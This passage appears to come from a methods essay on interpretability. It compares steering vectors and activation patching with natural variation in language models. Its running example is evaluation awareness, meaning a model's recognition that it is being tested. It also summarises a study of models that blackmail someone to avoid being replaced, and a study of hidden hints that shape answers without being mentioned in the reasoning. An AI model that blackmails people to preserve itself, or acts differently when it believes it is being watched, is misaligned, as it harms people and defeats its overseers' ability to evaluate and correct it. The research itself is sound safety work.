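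Comparing responses to the same prompt can therefore measure the effect of putting awareness into words, and of any awareness that arises during the reasoning, but not of awareness that the prompt produces immediately, because that is the same in every response. A steering vector can suppress both kinds. If remarks about testing have almost no effect but silent recognition has a large one, comparing responses could show little effect and steering a large one, and both results would be correct. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for unspoken awareness.

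### Replacing an activation with a natural one

Researchers can also use natural variation inside the model by recording an activation on one ordinary prompt and copying it into the model's run on another. This is still an intervention, and the copied activation may combine with the others in a way that no real prompt would produce. But the size of the copied activation comes from the model, whereas experimenters can make a steering coefficient as large as they like.

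Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, pair prompts that lead to different behaviour. Models say "I don't know" more often about obscure films than famous ones, for example. Installation copies a feature's value from the question about the obscure film ($o$) into the run on the famous one ($f$). Removal does the reverse. Let $B(p, z)$ be the average behaviour on prompt $p$ with the feature set to $z$, and let $z_o$ and $z_f$ be the feature's own values on the two prompts. Che and Li divide the effect of each swap by the natural difference in behaviour:

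$$\text{installation} = \frac{B(f, z_o) - B(f, z_f)}{B(o, z_o) - B(f, z_f)} \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B(o, z_o) - B(o, z_f)}{B(o, z_o) - B(f, z_f)}$$

A value of 1 means that the feature alone accounts for the whole difference.

Che and Li applied this to an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that earlier work had linked to unfamiliar names. Steering with the feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature near the top of its natural range, at the last token of the name only, the share rose by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it far beyond that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points. The original steering covered every token from the name to the end of the prompt, so the number of tokens steered matters as well as the size of the change.

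| What Che and Li swapped | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-name feature | Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Familiar-name feature | Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Direction from familiar to unfamiliar names | Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| The same kind of direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 features for matching a verb to its subject | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The four figures for the two name features come from 148 pairs, and none is clearly different from zero. Steering with the unfamiliar-name feature changes the model's behaviour by 46 points, but the best estimate is that the feature's natural values explain about an eighth of the natural difference. The last row shows that the test can detect a strong effect when there is one.

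Installing a value and removing it give opposite results in Llama and Gemma. Suppose two components carry the same information and either is enough to make the model decline. Installing the right value in one component produces the behaviour, but removing it from one changes nothing because the other still works. This is the Llama pattern. If the model needs both components, installing the value in one does nothing and removing it from one stops the behaviour, which is closer to the Gemma pattern. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests could easily reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

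### Choosing a number

When someone asks a model for a number between 1 and 40, every whole number in the range is a correct answer, but models choose some numbers far more often than others. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found one neuron in Qwen3-4B that strongly influences the choice. On prompts with wordings they had not used to find the neuron, setting it to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. Similar edits in two related models raised that share from 0% to 69% and from 15% to 95%.

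They then checked whether the neuron explains why the choice changes naturally. An ordinary request and a request for a uniformly random number lead to quite different choices, so Huang and Liu swapped the neuron's value between the two. They measured how far the swap moved the model's choices towards those in the other context:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{patched}},\, p_j^{\text{donor}})}{\sum_j \text{JS}(p_j^{\text{recipient}},\, p_j^{\text{donor}})}$$

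JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The donor is the context that supplies the value, and the recipient is the context that receives it. $F$ is 1 if the swap reproduces the donor's choices, 0 if it makes no progress, and negative if it moves the choices further from the donor's. In the three models, $F$ was 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001, though between 7% and 13% of individual swaps moved more than a tenth of the probability, some of them in the wrong direction.

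On another set of prompts, Huang and Liu transplanted the whole residual stream at the neuron's layer, which worked better than transplanting the neuron alone. $F$ was 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, compared with −0.06 and −0.04 for the neuron. The information that distinguishes the two requests is therefore partly present at that layer, but this neuron carries very little of it.

Strong steering and weak transfer can occur together. The effect of a small change in a neuron is roughly the neuron's influence on the output multiplied by the size of the change. A neuron can therefore have great influence and still explain almost nothing about a natural difference between two contexts if its value is nearly the same in both.

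### A steering vector and the model's own activation

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared a steering vector with the activation it might be thought to imitate. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They made the steering vector by averaging parts of the activations on correct prompts, and used it to try to restore the right answer on shuffled ones.

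The reference effect came from copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the effects of the other interventions as a share of that effect. The Qwen task was turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and the Llama task was translation.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
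| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add a random vector at the same full strength | 0.175 | Near zero or negative |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. If the effect were proportional to length, a change of natural size would have an effect of $0.544/77 \approx 0.007$ in Qwen and $0.824/26 \approx 0.032$ in Llama. The Qwen prediction matches what Shih and colleagues measured, and the Llama prediction is about twice the measured value. In Qwen at least, the vector seems to work mainly because it is so long, and the difference can be explained without a threshold.

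Direction matters too, but less in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, when all vectors had the same length, those built for other purposes, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended vector. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors worked nearly as well as the intended one.

The natural activation may have failed because it came from an early layer, where the final token had not yet collected much information from the examples. Later layers also attend to the shuffled examples and can undo a single correction, whereas repeated copying corrects the final token each time. Shih and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the layer and token they tested. They also chose one task per model because steering worked well on it, so the results are limited evidence about steering in general. But they do show that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the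 model would have had.

### Resampling the reasoning

Reasoning models offer another source of natural variation, because researchers can stop a response at any point and let the model continue many times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this to study the scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. For each of four models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail. At every sentence $S$, they resampled the rest of the response 100 times and kept the continuations that began with something different in meaning. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

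$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\,\right]$$

Comparing different next sentences sampled after the same text is a stronger study design than comparing whole responses. Because the preceding text is identical and the model's random sampling determines what comes next, no earlier part of the reasoning can be a hidden common cause of that sentence and the outcome. However, sampling changes a whole sentence, not just one idea. A sentence that expresses doubt may also announce a different plan, and we can't tell from the comparison which of the two changed the outcome.

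Models often repeat an idea after a researcher has removed it. Macar and colleagues define an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed before it stops returning, and they compute a second importance score from continuations in which it never returns. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on blackmail, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations, and that recognising leverage and making a plan drive the decision.

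The second score loses some of the benefit of random sampling. Selecting continuations in which a plan to blackmail never returns will mostly select ones where the model decided against blackmail, so planning sentences are almost bound to look important. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because its score stayed close to zero even though the selection would tend to exaggerate its importance too. Resampling until awareness disappears, as in the eight-model study, raises the same concern.

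Macar and colleagues also studied information that affects the answer but never appears in the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. From 40 questions where the hint worked, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied opening sentences from this reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. With a hint, the model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often.

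Unspoken awareness of a test could influence reasoning in the same way, through many small choices about what to consider. Removing the one sentence that mentions a test would then remove little of that influence. Nobody appears to have done the transplant for evaluation awareness, although it would be straightforward. A researcher could take reasoning from a prompt that looks like a test, remove any mention of testing, and give it to the model with a more realistic version of the same request.

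### Edits that the model reacts to

An older approach edits the text by hand. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) inserted a mistake into one step of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer changed, the model was probably using its written reasoning. An unchanged answer was harder to interpret, because the model might not have used the reasoning or might have noticed the mistake.

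Macar and colleagues compared four kinds of sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by raising doubts or ethical concerns: sentences written by hand, taken from other models, taken from the same model in other contexts, and resampled from the model at the same point in its reasoning. The resampled sentences had large effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely, while the other three kinds barely changed the outcome. In the blackmail scenario, those three kinds had no visible effect on the next few lines of reasoning 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 11% for resampled sentences.

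The difference may come partly from content. A model that raises a doubt in its own words may phrase it in a way that leads naturally to another plan, while a general remark about ethics may not. But sentences from a different context did no better when they came from the same model than when they came from other models, so fit with the surrounding text seems to matter more than the source. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) similarly reports that models were equally good at detecting changes to their own reasoning and to that of other models.

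In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step, then changed a digit in one step. The model followed the changed digit 39.3% of the time, averaged over the steps. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model mostly doesn't use the steps it writes.

To find out whether the edit caused this, they looked at attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. For one of the steps, they compared three conditions:

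| Attention pattern | Model follows the changed digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to the pattern from other edited problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to the pattern from problems without an edit | 73.3% |

The second row controls for the effect of fixing the attention. With the normal pattern, the model used the written step most of the time, but when its attention could adjust, it relied on the faulty step much less and usually found the correct number elsewhere. Changes made in the middle layers (5 to 19) were also much more likely to affect the answer than changes in earlier ones, perhaps because the model detects the inconsistency in the early layers.

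Kang and colleagues tested this on one model and a task whose correct answer is easy to recover, and the step in the table showed one of the clearest patterns. Fixing the attention pattern is also an intervention, so 73.3% may not be the true figure for undisturbed reasoning. The experiment still shows that a small effect from editing a step is weak evidence that the step has no role.

In the eight-model study, the inserted sentences came from a short list written in advance, so their tiny effect may be partly due to models ignoring text that doesn't fit the context. But that can't explain why the models' spontaneous remarks also had little effect.

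### Agreement and disagreement

| Natural comparison | Imposed change | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | Same effect | The state drives the behaviour in ordinary use, or both estimates share a confounder |
| Little effect | Clear effect | The edit is much larger than natural differences, works by another route, or changes something that the natural comparison holds fixed |
| Clear effect | Little effect | A hidden cause affects both the state and the behaviour, or the model compensates for the edit |
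| Little effect | Little effect | The state has no effect, or neither method changed it |

**Agreement** is reassuring to the extent that the two methods could have failed for different reasons. Often they couldn't. Suppose the researcher in the invented example builds a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of the 100 responses without a mention from that of the 100 with one. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations on prompts A and B, and suppose the mention itself leaves no trace in them. The vector is then

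$$v = (0.8a + 0.2b) - (0.2a + 0.8b) = 0.6\,(a - b)$$

which contains nothing about awareness and only the difference between the prompts. Steering with it would probably make the model refuse more, in agreement with the pooled comparison, and both would be wrong for the same reason. Building the vector from pairs of responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

Shih and colleagues provide a better example of agreement. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed that state inside the model without altering the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the changed state 80% to 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. An activation copied from a single real occurrence of the other state worked as well as one built from averages. The answer also changed with the next move, which wouldn't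 have happened if the vector had merely favoured one answer.

In the studies of unfamiliar names and number choice, steering had an effect but natural variation showed none. Before concluding that the steering effect is artificial, a researcher should check how much the state varies naturally. Suppose steering by 10 units raises compliance by 20 points, but the state differs by only half a unit between responses with and without a remark about testing. If the effect is linear, the natural difference in compliance should be 1 point. With compliance around 20%, a researcher would need about 25,000 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A null result with 500 per group would be consistent with both a 1-point effect and no effect.

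A fair comparison uses the effect per unit of change in the activation, for both natural variation and steering. A researcher could measure the range of values that occur naturally, steer only within that range, and see whether the two effects per unit match. If the natural range is very narrow, a steering result from outside it may be correct but irrelevant to the model's ordinary behavior, because the activation never reaches those values without steering.

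Two properties may also always change together in natural data, and Joshi and colleagues point out that no method can then separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every realistic test in a collection is also a dangerous request, researchers can't use the collection to tell whether a model responds to the test or to the danger. They would have to write harmless tests, as well as dangerous requests that don't look like tests.

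If an effect appears only in the natural comparison, the first explanation to consider is confounding, especially if the comparison runs across prompts. The edited-digit experiment is a reason to consider other explanations too. The model may reach the same answer by another route when the state is changed, which would mask the state's usual role. An inserted sentence that doesn't fit the context may also have no effect where the model's own sentence would. Repeating the imposed change with natural values or resampled text can help distinguish these explanations.

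**Awareness that the model doesn't state** is hard to study with either method. If researchers sort responses by what the model says, those with unstated awareness go in the wrong group. Sorting by a reading of the activations would help if the reading were reliable, but a reading taken at the start of the reasoning would be the same for every response to a given prompt. To vary unstated awareness naturally, researchers therefore have to vary the prompt, for example by replacing an obviously invented company name with a plausible one. They can assign this small change at random across hundreds of scenarios. However, it may also make the request seem more serious or the victim more real, and the model could respond to that instead.
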